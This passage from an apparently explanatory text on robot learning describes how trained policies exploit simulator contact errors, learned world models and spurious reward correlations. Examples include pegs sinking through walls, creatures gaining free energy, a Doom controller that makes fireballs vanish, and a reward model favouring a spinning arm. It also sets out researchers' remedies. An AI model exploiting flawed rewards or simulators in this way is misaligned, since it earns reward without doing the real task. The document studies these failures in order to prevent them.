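| 120 | 17 mm | 0.42 mm |
| 1,000 | 2 mm | 0.05 mm |

Tang and colleagues ran their physics at 120 steps a second, the highest rate they found practical. At that rate, a peg moving at 0.05 m/s would not pass all the way through a wall in one step, but it could still sink into the wall by most of the clearance around the peg.

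Continuous collision detection instead computes whether and when two objects first touch as they move from one position to the next. It catches the fast part at any speed but takes longer to run, especially for rotating objects, whose points travel along curves. Without it, the policy partly controls the error because it sets the robot's speed. The part may never tunnel if the robot pushes it gently, but may do so regularly if the robot slams it forward.

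### Creatures that gained free energy

Contact errors can also create energy. Suppose a 1 kg block moving down at 1 m/s just touches a floor with the 10,000 N/m spring from before. In a simulation running at 60 steps a second, the floor exerts no force during the first step, because there is no overlap yet, and the block sinks 17 mm. In the next step, the spring pushes back with 167 newtons for a sixtieth of a second. The block leaves the floor at 1.8 m/s, with three times the energy it arrived with. A policy rewarded for speed or height could repeat that bounce indefinitely.

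Researchers encountered such effects decades ago, when they used genetic algorithms like the one behind the evolved radio to evolve simulated bodies instead of circuits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes from researchers in the field, chosen from 90 submissions. One category, "unintended debugging", covers searches that found and exploited bugs unknown to the programmers. In 1994, co-author Karl Sims had evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks.

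Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples includes two simulator exploits by Sims's creatures. Some clapped parts of their bodies together and gained energy from a fault in collision detection. Others twitched, which built up simulation errors until they travelled at unrealistic speeds. The list also describes creatures that Cheney and colleagues evolved in 2013, which sank into the floor between time steps and gained energy when the floor pushed them out.

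Twitching can pay because of errors in integration, the repeated addition that turns forces into motion. The simplest method computes both the new position and the new velocity from the old values. For a limb that swings like a mass on a spring, with angular frequency $\omega$, this method multiplies the energy at every step by

$$1 + h^2\omega^2 .$$

If $h\omega$ is 0.1, the limb's energy grows by 1% per step and by 82% over 60 steps, whereas a real limb would gain none. The gain per step rises with the square of the frequency, so fast twitches gain far more energy than slow strides. The earlier update, which uses the new velocity to compute the new position, avoids this steady growth if the steps are short enough.

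Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories they received, so the collection can't show how common such exploits are. They also explain that little had been published before because researchers tended to treat such results as obstacles, fix the bug and move on.

### A reward for a peg inside the wall

A reward for assembly usually checks where the parts end up. Tang and colleagues counted a peg as inserted when the height of its base was within 3 mm of the bottom of the hole and reference points on the peg were within 10 cm of matching points on the socket. This test is sensible for real metal parts, because a peg can hardly get that low near the socket without going through the opening. In a simulator, however, the peg might tunnel through the socket or gradually sink through it under steady pressure. Either way, it reaches the right height and earns the success bonus. In the notation of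 Everitt and colleagues, the observed reward $\hat R$ is high and the true reward $\dot R$ is zero.

An *interpenetration* is an overlap of two solid bodies that could not occur in the real world. Chen and colleagues measured how often it accompanied success. They trained one policy in Bullet and another in their own simulator, Midas, which prevents such overlaps. The task was to lower a cylinder with a radius of 35 mm into a container with an inner radius of 40 mm. The reward at each step rose with the cylinder's downward speed inside the container, and a successful policy also earned a bonus of

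$$100 + 100\left(1 - \frac{s}{S}\right),$$

where $s$ is the number of steps it took and $S$ is the maximum allowed.

After about 20 rounds of training, the Bullet policy succeeded in around 75% of tests and the Midas policy in over 90%. The team then trained both policies for 30 rounds, ran 200 tests and plotted where the cylinder's centre ended up in each success. The cylinder fits without touching the wall only if its centre is within 5 mm of the container's axis. In 95% of the Bullet policy's successes, the centre was farther out than that, so the cylinder was embedded in the wall, which happened in none of the Midas policy's successes.

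The speed bonus may have contributed, since a path through the wall can be shorter than one that first lines up with the opening, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. They evaluated each policy only in the simulator used to train it, so the experiment does not show how the Bullet policy would have performed on a physical arm, though a real wall would have stopped the cylinder from ending where it did in simulation.

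When the team reduced the gap to 1 mm, the Midas policy succeeded in 85% of tests and the Bullet policy in 2 of 100. Bullet's 1 mm margin would have filled the gap. Bullet therefore seems to have blocked possible insertions in the second task, although it had rewarded impossible ones in the first.

### Discounting rewards that depend on overlap

Tang and colleagues kept their fast simulator and changed how much each execution counted in training. They wanted a robot arm to pick up pegs, gears and electrical plugs and fit them into place. Standard methods were enough to learn picking and placing, but produced only about 12% success at insertion. The team responded with three changes, one of which, the *simulation-aware policy update*, deals with interpenetration. It works as follows:

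1. For each execution, the program takes the three-dimensional models of the peg and the socket, with their positions and orientations.
2. It samples 1,000 points on the surface of the peg and inside it, and converts them to the socket's coordinates.
3. For each point it finds the nearest place on the socket's surface. If the point lies inside the socket's material, the distance to that place is its depth.
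4. The largest depth among the 1,000 points is the interpenetration depth $d$.
5. If $d$ is more than 1 mm, the learning algorithm ignores the execution's reward.
6. Otherwise, it multiplies the total reward by $1 - \tanh(d/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a constant that sets how quickly the weight falls.

An execution without overlap keeps its full reward, because $\tanh$ starts at 0 and rises towards 1 as the overlap deepens. If $\epsilon$ is 1 mm, a depth of 0.2 mm leaves 80% of the reward, 0.5 mm leaves 54%, and 0.9 mm leaves 28%. The multiplication discourages overlap only if the total is positive, since shrinking a negative total would raise it. The paper defines $d$ as a maximum in its text but as a mean in its summary of the rewards.

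To test the update, the team trained peg insertion policies in four ways: with no correction, with the 1 mm cutoff alone, with the weighting alone, and with both. All four used the other two changes. The team tested each policy with five random seeds and 1,000 simulated trials per seed. They calculated success rates for all trials, and separately for trials in which the overlap stayed below 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 mm.

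The policy trained with both the cutoff and the weighting had a success rate between 84.9% and 87.6% at every overlap limit. None of the other three policies exceeded 40%, whether the team counted all trials or only those with less than 0.5 mm of overlap.

The size of that gap is surprising. If the uncorrected policy had simply learned to push pegs through walls, it should have scored well when every success counted, as the Bullet policy did, but it did badly by both standards. Misleading rewards from occasional overlaps may have kept it from learning any reliable method, physically valid or not. It is also unclear why each half of the correction failed alone. If $\epsilon$ were 1 mm, the weighting would leave less than 4% of the reward at a depth of 2 mm, so the cutoff would remove little more. But an execution with a tiny reward still enters the update as an example of failure, while an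 ignored one has no influence. Tang and colleagues don't explore this difference. They used five seeds to vary the tests but don't describe repeated training runs for each variant, so chance in training may account for part of the gap.

The team then ran the trained policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. In 120 insertion trials with pegs, gears and plugs, the robot inserted the part at least partway 110 times and fully 100 times (83%). When it also had to find, pick up and carry the part, it succeeded in 107 of 120 trials (89%). It had never trained on the electrical plugs. Almost all the failures came from parts that slipped in the gripper or wedged in the opening.

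These results show that policies trained with the update can work on real parts, but not how much the update contributed, because the trials on the arm included no policy trained without it. The trials also relied on another new technique, which adds up the policy's small movements so that friction in the robot's joints can't cancel them.

The method is easy to add to an existing simulator, but it needs a geometric check for every execution and discards some of the simulated experience. The check can miss a small overlap that falls between the sample points. The update accounts only for the depth of overlap, so a policy could still earn reward from incorrect friction or a bounce with too much energy.

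### Preventing overlap altogether

Midas builds on a method called incremental potential contact, which rules out overlap at the source. At each step it chooses the new positions $x$ that minimise

$$I(x) + h^2\big(\Psi(x) + B(x) + P(x)\big).$$

Here $I$ accounts for the objects' inertia, $\Psi$ for their stiffness, $P$ for the robot's joints, and $B$ for contact and friction. The contact part of $B$ is zero until two surfaces come within a small distance $\hat d$ of each other. In the original method, it then grows with the gap $g$ as

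$$-(g - \hat d)^2 \ln\frac{g}{\hat d},$$

which tends to infinity as $g$ approaches zero. Positions that close the gap completely would have infinite cost. A continuous collision check at every stage of the minimisation prevents the search from jumping across the barrier.

In one test, a simulated gripper lifted a thin cup, set it down and let go, and the cup stayed whole even at ten times the grip force. In the Bullet physics engine, however, one jaw went through the cup's 2 mm wall, and the cup stuck to the gripper when it opened. A reward based on whether the cup rises with the hand would have rewarded that grasp.

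All this takes more computation. Midas describes each rigid object with 12 numbers instead of the usual six, because the extra freedom keeps its collision checks simple, and it has to solve a minimisation problem at every step. Chen and colleagues compare the two simulators by rounds of training and give no running times, so Midas might lose its advantage if the two were compared by time. They also report no trials on a physical robot. Even with a guarantee against overlap, the user still has to supply the material properties. If the friction coefficient is wrong, a simulated grasp can hold where a real one would slip.

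### Learning collisions from real impacts

Some tasks depend on what happens after an impact. He and colleagues had a robot arm strike small blocks so that they slid across a table to a target. Simulating the right speed and spin mattered much more here than preventing overlap, since a policy trained on wrong predictions gets rewarded for strikes that would send a real block off course.

Their method, CLASH, replaces the collision calculation with a small neural network. The team first trained the network on 100,000 collisions in MuJoCo, a standard robotics simulator, with a wide range of friction and damping values. Next they recorded ten real impacts with a motion capture system and searched for the friction and damping values that made the network's predictions match the recordings. Finally they adjusted the network itself on the same ten impacts, taking only ten small steps to avoid overfitting.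 The resulting simulator uses the network when two blocks collide and MuJoCo for everything else.

The team tested predictions on 100 further impacts per setting and counted a prediction as accurate if its relative error was below 10%. For a half-cylinder, the network was accurate 76% of the time, compared with 64% for MuJoCo, whose parameters were also fitted to real data. For square and triangular blocks, the network was only about five percentage points better than MuJoCo, at 55% and 54%. A network trained on the ten real impacts alone did worse than MuJoCo for every shape, so most of the first network's usefulness came from the simulator it was meant to correct.

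The team then used reinforcement learning to train policies that pushed the half-cylinder along a route with repeated strikes. Each policy had ten trials per route on the physical robot:

| Simulator used in training | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 4/10 | 2/10 | 1/10 |
| MuJoCo with the learned collision model | 8/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 |

The learned model did better on all three routes, succeeding in 18 of 30 trials against 7, though ten trials per route is a small sample. The same trained policy attempted every route, so the comparison does not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

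CLASH is unusual among these remedies because it also saves time. In a related task, a search for the best single strike took 42 to 48% less time than in MuJoCo alone. But CLASH takes a lot of preparation, because every new pair of shapes needs its own network and recorded impacts, and the team's motion capture system used 16 cameras. The square and triangular blocks still ended up at badly wrong angles, probably because the simulator inaccurately modeled the friction that slows a spinning block. The collision model is a neural network, so it can have errors that a policy might exploit, as can simulators that are neural networks throughout.

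### Training the policy to cope

In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) left the simulator's contact calculation unchanged and trained policies to tolerate its errors. They used a newer version of the simulation software behind IndustReal, with clearances as small as 0.02 mm, and gave the policy readings from force sensors in the robot's fingertips. During training they randomised friction, the stiffness of the robot's controller and the supposed position of the hole. They also multiplied the force readings by a random factor between 0 and 2, and set them to zero throughout 30% of executions. A policy can't depend on exact simulated forces if their scale changes from one execution to the next, but it can still learn that a push from the left means the peg should move right.

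On the physical robot, with clearances of 0.02 mm, policies with force readings inserted a hexagonal peg in 20 of 20 trials and an L-shaped peg in 18 of 20. Without force readings, policies inserted the hexagonal peg in 10 trials and the L-shaped peg in 6. In an official benchmark with five hole shapes and four clearances for each, the robot completed all 20 insertions. A single policy trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 152 of 160 trials with eight other kinds of real part, including USB plugs, gears and connectors from electric vehicles.

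The tightest holes in these hardware trials left 0.02 mm of clearance, far less than the 1 mm of overlap that Tang and colleagues tolerated in training. The robot's success with these holes is good evidence that a simulator need not be exact if the policy can guide itself by touch and the training conditions vary enough. The simulated success rate could not have shown this, because the reward had no term for interpenetration.

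The team did catch one case of reward hacking, and it involved no contact error. An earlier reward scored the distance between points on the peg and their targets. For an upright peg, this distance is

$$\sqrt{d_{xy}^2 + d_z^2},$$

where $d_{xy}$ is the horizontal error and $d_z$ the vertical one. A peg that rests on the rim directly above a hole 25 mm deep is 25 mm from its target. A peg that stands beside the socket at the right height, 20 mm to one side, is only 20 mm away and scores better. When the policy failed to enter a tight hole, it learned to put the peg down next to it.

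A perfect physics engine would have given the same reward, since a real peg can also stand beside a socket. The fault was in the objective, as with the boat race. Ma and colleagues fixed it by multiplying the reward for vertical progress by $e^{-100\,d_{xy}}$, where $d_{xy}$ is the horizontal offset in metres. The multiplier leaves 14% of that reward at an offset of 20 mm and 90% at 1 mm. For a hexagonal peg, the success rate in simulation rose from almost zero to 98%.

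Their approach requires force sensors, and a person has to guide the arm by hand to show it where each new hole is. The policies also did worse on unfamiliar shapes. In simulation, they averaged 94% success on the shape and clearance they had trained on but 71% on other shapes. A policy trained on triangular holes succeeded only 33% of the time with L-shaped ones.

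## Errors in learned simulators

CLASH replaced a physics engine's collision calculation with a neural network. A *learned simulator*, also called a world model, replaces the whole engine with one. The network learns from recordings what usually follows each action, without hand-written rules for contact or friction. Its predictions are therefore least reliable in situations the recordings leave out.

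### How a wrong prediction becomes a wrong reward

A recording supplies many examples of a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$ and the state $s_{t+1}$ that followed. Training adjusts a network $M$ until its predictions come close to the recorded next states. To train a policy $\pi$, the program starts from a recorded state and lets the two networks take turns:

$$a_t = \pi(\hat s_t), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = M(\hat s_t, a_t),$$

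where the hat marks a predicted state. The result is an imagined execution, and the learning algorithm receives $r(\hat s_t, a_t)$ instead of $r(s_t, a_t)$. Suppose the reward is 1 for every step a robot stays on its feet. If a real robot would stumble and fall but $M$ predicts that it stays upright, the formula correctly scores a state that would never have occurred.

A learned simulator uses each prediction as the input for the next, so errors can grow. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, compared two ways of training the same network. One trained it to predict each step from the true previous state, and the other trained it to predict eight steps in a row from its own output. The first network's error was 10% lower than the second's after one step, but twice as high after 100 steps and five times as high after 368. Policy training in this simulator uses imagined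 runs of 100 steps, so an engineer who checked only single-step accuracy would have picked the worse network.

### Fireballs in Doom

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) described an early case from the video game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw across a room. They recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network compressed each picture to 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A search then tuned a small controller inside these predictions, with a reward equal to the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

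In some runs of early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. No moves in the real game have these effects. The controller could also read the simulator's internal state, which made these moves easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the trick harder by adding randomness. Their network produced a probability distribution over possible next states, and a setting called temperature controlled how random the samples from it were.

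| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any policy earned the maximum reward, so the reward carried no information about dodging, and the trained controller did no better in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. At higher temperatures fireballs appeared, and a movement that extinguished one in one sampled future was less likely to work in the next. Too much randomness, however, made the simulated game too hard to learn from.

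Choosing the temperature by its score in the simulator would have selected the worst setting. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best one by playing the real game 100 times at each temperature, which would be much harder to do with a robot.

### A recording without a fall

Singh's audit covers the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator describes the robot with 45 numbers, such as its speed, its tilt and the angles of its 12 joints. A second network predicts foot contacts and falls. The original team released a trained model and one recording, whose 10,000 rows cover 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground and show no falls.

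Singh rebuilt the simulator, checked that the code matched the release exactly, and trained it on eight of the recording's ten episodes. Singh then trained policies inside it on 4,096 imagined robots at a time. Singh had no physical robot, so ran the final tests in a hand-built model of ANYmal D in MuJoCo, the physics engine that CLASH also used. The original team's policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, so a competent policy could walk in the hand-built model.

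| | Three rebuilt simulators | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined reward of the trained policy | 3.79 to 5.13 | 2.07 |
| Test episodes in physics that ended in a fall | All 80 | 10% |
| Distance from the training data | 6.6 to 7.9 | 1.9 |

The policies that always fell had received the higher rewards in training. In the rebuilt simulators, at most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true history just before a real fall, they predicted the fall in no more than 12% of cases. Unstable movement therefore barely reduced a policy's reward during training.

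The last row of the table shows how far each policy strayed from the simulator's training data. Singh measured the distance from a policy's imagined states and commands to that data, then divided it by the same distance for the original team's policy. A value of 1 would mean that the new policy stayed as close to the data as the original team's did. The training procedure made straying more likely, because only 12.8% of the walking speeds and turning rates it set as targets were close to any in the recording.

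The missing falls can't be the whole explanation, because the released model also missed all eight of its own policy's falls that Singh checked. Its policy may have done better because it stayed closer to states like those in the model's training data. The released model had probably learned from about 750 times as much data as the three rebuilt simulators, and its training reward included a penalty for uncertain predictions, which theirs lacked. The audit doesn't separate these possible causes. The released model's advantage was also modest, since two later policies trained in it fell in 37% of episodes on average.

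### A formal definition

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem by how a simulator ranks policies. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under the real dynamics $T$, and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ its expected reward in the simulator. The reward formula is the same in both. The simulator is exploitable if the available policies include two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

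$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

An example from one of the paper's proofs can be read as a robot that is either upright or fallen. It earns 1 per step while upright and can't get up again. One policy always takes careful steps, which in reality never cause a fall. The other always takes hasty steps, which cause a fall 5% of the time. The simulator has the two the wrong way round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected rewards are:

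| Policy | In reality | In the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Careful steps | 100 | 16.8 |
| Hasty steps | 16.8 | 100 |

No single prediction is off by more than five percentage points, yet training in this simulator would choose the policy that falls.

The main theorem applies when there are finitely many states, all reachable, at least two actions, and a discount factor below 1. The policies under consideration must also include some policy and every slight variation of its action probabilities. Under these conditions, a simulator is exploitable unless the policies have exactly the same ranking in the simulator as in reality, or all policies earn equal reward in either the simulator or reality.

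The proof relies on small changes to a policy. If one of them raises the reward in the simulator and lowers it in reality, the policies just before and after that change form an exploitable pair. If no small change does this, the mathematical form of $J$ forces the simulated and real rankings of policies to agree everywhere. The result still holds if the designer considers only nearly optimal policies.

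The theorem is less alarming than the title, because a reversal may be tiny and training may never find it. A second theorem limits its size. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between predicted and real probabilities for any state and action, and let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simulator and reality cannot both favour opposite policies by more than

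$$h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this limit is 83 when $h$ is 100 but 3.1 when $h$ is 10, which is a good argument for short imagined executions. But $\delta$ is a worst case over every state, including those that no recording covers. A simulator trained on flawless walking can be accurate on average but predict so badly after a stumble that $\delta$ is near 1, and then the limit rules out very little.

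### Adding failures to the recordings

When a recording contains no falls, the obvious remedy is to record some. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on released simulators for robot arms in *World Models Dream of Success*. They altered the movements in successful demonstrations from some point on, for example by loosening the grip or letting go early. They executed every altered version to check whether it failed, then trained the simulators further on the results.

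One of these simulators estimates the value of a planned series of actions, and the team counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. In a set of simulated tasks, they compared extra training on the official data alone with extra training that included the altered demonstrations:

| | Official data only | With altered demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted to succeed | 80% | 30% |
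| Successes predicted to fail | 31% | 38% |
| Chance that a random success gets a higher value than a random failure | 50% | 74% |

The last row is the most informative, because a simulator can avoid mistaking failures for successes by always predicting failure. On another set of tasks, the same simulator predicted success for only 2.5% of failures but predicted failure for 99% of successes. The 30% figure is from the best of four training runs, which averaged 38%.

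The team tested a second simulator, which predicts video, on a physical Franka arm that picked up and placed a cup. They compared its predicted images for failing actions with recordings of a success and a failure. After extra training on successful demonstrations, its predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences looked more like the success than the failure, compared with 10 of 30 after training that included failures.

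The kind of failure used in training seems to matter. In a matched comparison, training on 140 altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successes and failures, compared with only 0.014 for 140 ordinary failures by a policy. An altered demonstration starts out exactly like a success, so the network has to use the robot's actions to tell them apart. However, the test failures were also altered demonstrations, which favoured training on that kind.

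Better predictions did not make the robot better at its tasks. The first simulator also chooses the robot's actions. Its average success rate was 96.6% with the altered demonstrations and 96.8% without them. In a simulated kitchen, a short round of training focused on failed grasps cut success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17.

*Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) trained policies inside a simulator that had learned from failures. Adding 8,000 failed executions of a pushing task to the training data raised the best policy's success rate from 20.5% to 22.5%. With the same data, the success rate of a policy that imitated the recordings fell from 15.1% to 13.6%, because it copied the failures.

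Failure data may not always be necessary. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows a simulator that produced realistic failures, such as stopping short of the target, after fine-tuning only on successful demonstrations. The simulator may have learned about failure from its earlier training data.

### Penalties for leaving the data

Another remedy keeps the policy where the simulator is reliable. The follow-up to the Robotic World Model makes five predictions of each next state and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the reward. The predictions tend to disagree more on unfamiliar motions.

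In Singh's tests of the released model, disagreement was a good guide to which predictions were worst, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps (1 would be a perfect match). But it greatly understated the size of the errors. Singh would have had to multiply it by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps to reflect their size. Because this factor changes during an execution, a fixed penalty can't correct for it.

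The penalty can also create a new way to earn reward. Singh trained another simulator from scratch on 6 million steps of MuJoCo data, a quarter of which came from earlier policies, many of them prone to falling. Its five predictions disagreed more than the released model's did, and the penalty exceeded any reward a policy could earn by walking. The policy therefore learned to end each imagined episode immediately, and the average length fell from 228 steps to 1. Singh also found two mistakes in how this simulator was trained, so its failure is weak evidence about the value of the extra data.

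A simpler approach limits how far the policy can move from its starting behaviour. In the pushing study, a moderate limit consistently produced better results than imitation alone, while a loose one produced worse results. *WoVR* (2026) reduces how many steps the simulator has to predict in a row, and *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to actions whose predicted outcomes look unreliable.

### Correction with real executions

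As a policy improves, it reaches states that the original recordings don't cover. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore proposed a loop in which the policy acts in the real environment, the simulator learns from the new data, and the policy trains in the simulator again.

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this loop to a physical arm that stacked blocks, opened books and scooped snacks. The simulator learned from the arm's successes and failures, then generated many imagined executions. A vision-language model, which can itself be wrong, selected the ones it judged successful, and the policy learned to imitate these along with the real successes. The success rate rose 39.2 percentage points above that of the starting policy. The team credits the imagined executions with an improvement of 11.6%, so much of the gain probably came from real practice.

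Correcting a learned simulator can also backfire. Singh fine-tuned the released ANYmal simulator on data from the MuJoCo robot and tested 18 copies saved along the way. All 18 predicted the MuJoCo robot's motion better than the original simulator did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that mostly failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause this failure.

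Singh doesn't know why. The difference from *VLAW* may be partly due to how the policies learned. *VLAW*'s policy imitated selected successes, whereas the ANYmal policies were trained to maximize reward, which makes a policy more likely to exploit a simulator's errors.

Running the original team's policy inside each copy was a better check. This test measured how well the policy followed its commands and how much the five predictions disagreed. These measures had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84 with how well newly trained policies walked. The test requires a policy that already works, which a team building its first simulator may not have. Every copy was also fine-tuned from the same released model, so the test may only have measured how far each copy had moved from that model.

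## Spurious correlations in learned reward functions

A reward model can learn the wrong reward even from people who never make a mistake, because it is trained on a limited set of examples. If something irrelevant accompanies success in all of them, either one could be the reason people approved.

### Learning from comparisons

OpenAI's simulated grasping hand was an example of preference-based reward learning, in which people choose between pairs of executions or clips. Most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers execution $A$ to execution $B$ is

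$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}},$$

where $R(A)$ is the total reward of $A$. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the reward function, usually a neural network, to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so comparisons can't determine some properties of the reward, however many people make. If all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes none of the probabilities. But that constant matters if a policy can affect when an episode ends, as with the robot that could end its penalties by returning to its charging dock. Comparisons also can't determine how much each of two features contributes to the reward if the features always change together.

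### Still water at the goal

Suppose a robot carries a glass of water to a goal. At each step, the reward model receives two features: $g$, which is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and $q$, which is 1 when the water is still and 0 when it ripples. The reward for the step is $w_g g + w_q q$. In every training comparison, one clip shows the robot at the goal with still water, and the other shows it on the move with ripples. The first clip leads by $w_g + w_q$ per step, so only this sum affects how well the model fits the data:

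| $w_g$ | $w_q$ | Lead per step in training comparisons | Reward per step for standing still elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Developers often penalize the sum of the squared weights to limit overfitting. That sum is 16 for weights of 4 and 0 but only 8 for weights of 2 and 2, so training splits the credit evenly. A robot can then get half the full reward by stopping anywhere.

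That can be enough to change what the robot learns. If an execution lasts $H$ steps and the goal is $n$ steps away, going to the goal earns $4(H-n)$ and standing still from the start earns $2H$. When the journey takes more than half the execution, the best policy is to stand still, although nobody ever preferred that.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, turned this situation into Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark of six tasks in small grid worlds (this Chen is not the one behind Midas). In three tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stays in place. In the other three, an irrelevant property, such as the colour of a key, coincides with the goal 90% of the time in training but not in testing.

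The team's own method, IMPEC, sorts executions into a single ranking instead of comparing separate pairs. Its reward model keeps a probability distribution over its weights, and the program picks the execution whose place in the ranking would most reduce the uncertainty about those weights. Placing an execution takes a few comparisons, and its place implies a preference between it and every other execution in the ranking. With 31 executions already ranked, five comparisons are enough to place another and yield up to 31 training labels.

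The team trained a policy on each learned reward and measured its true reward, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Ordinary comparisons | Most informative pairs | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripples, empty grid | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 7.3 ± 10.0 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Ripples, moving obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 5.3 ± 6.8 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Ripples, lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 13.3 ± 8.4 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Lava, goal usually in one place | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
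| Fetch a key, usually yellow | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 9.9 ± 2.5 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
| Go to a door, usually in the top wall | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |

The spreads are large because some runs learned to reward the goal and others the spurious feature. IMPEC mostly reduced the number of bad runs. With only five runs per task, Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also kept the noise in the preferences low, which favors IMPEC because it turns one wrong answer into many wrong labels. Choosing the most informative pairs, another possible remedy, did worse than ordinary comparisons in two of the three ripple tasks.

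### An arm that folds and spins

Before 2022, the evidence that learned rewards pick up spurious correlations was mostly anecdotal. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of the problem. Its three main tasks used simulated robot arms. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In the other two tasks, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm.

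The team ran an expert policy with different amounts of random action mixed in to get executions of varying quality. They compared every pair and used the true reward to label the better one, so the labels contained no human error. The largest set had 324 executions and 52,326 comparisons. They then fitted a reward model and trained a policy on it for a million steps, with three random seeds.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
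|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy received a higher learned reward than the competent one (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher), so poor policy training can't explain these failures.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast, even though the reward model correctly gave a lower score to an execution in which the arm only folded than to one in which it reached the target. To find the cause, Tien and colleagues computed the gradient of the learned reward with respect to each input, which measures how much the reward would change if that input rose slightly. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the force the motors use. But the training data happened to slightly overrepresent states with both high reward and high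 rotation speed, and the learned reward had a small positive gradient for speed.

A small gradient does little damage within the range of the training data. Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.05 to the reward. An arm turning at a speed of 2 gains 0.1, which hardly affects a comparison. An arm turning at 100, outside that range, gains 5 at every step, which can outweigh everything the model has correctly learned about the target.

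Rotation speed is a *distractor feature*, an input with no influence on the true reward. When the team removed such features from the Reacher model's input, the policies improved greatly, almost in proportion to the number removed. This works only if someone knows which inputs are irrelevant. It is also hard to apply to a reward model that uses camera images, because no single input corresponds to speed or colour.

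Removing distractors did not help with feeding, because the main error there involved a feature that does matter. Let $y$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in metres, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. A sensible reward is $-|y|$, which is highest at the mouth. Since most executions approached from the front, the model learned something closer to $y$. The two are equal up to the mouth, but 20 cm behind it $-|y|$ is −0.2 and $y$ is 0.2, so the robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth towards the back of the head. The test comparisons came from the same kind of executions as the training data, so the 97.6% test accuracy did not reveal the error.

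The team also measured how much each policy's behavior differed from the data used to fit its reward. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two and used its output to estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. The estimate was higher with distractors than without them in itch scratching (18.7 against 8.6) but lower in feeding (4.7 against 7.0).

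Leaving out a relevant input can be worse than including an irrelevant one. In another feeding experiment, the reward model received no information about the food. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant features. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so information about the food was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

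### More data, larger models and new comparisons

The usual response to a misfitting model is to collect more data. Tien and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three sizes of dataset:

| Comparisons | Accuracy, Reacher | Success, Reacher | Success, feeding | Success, itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | 43.7% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |

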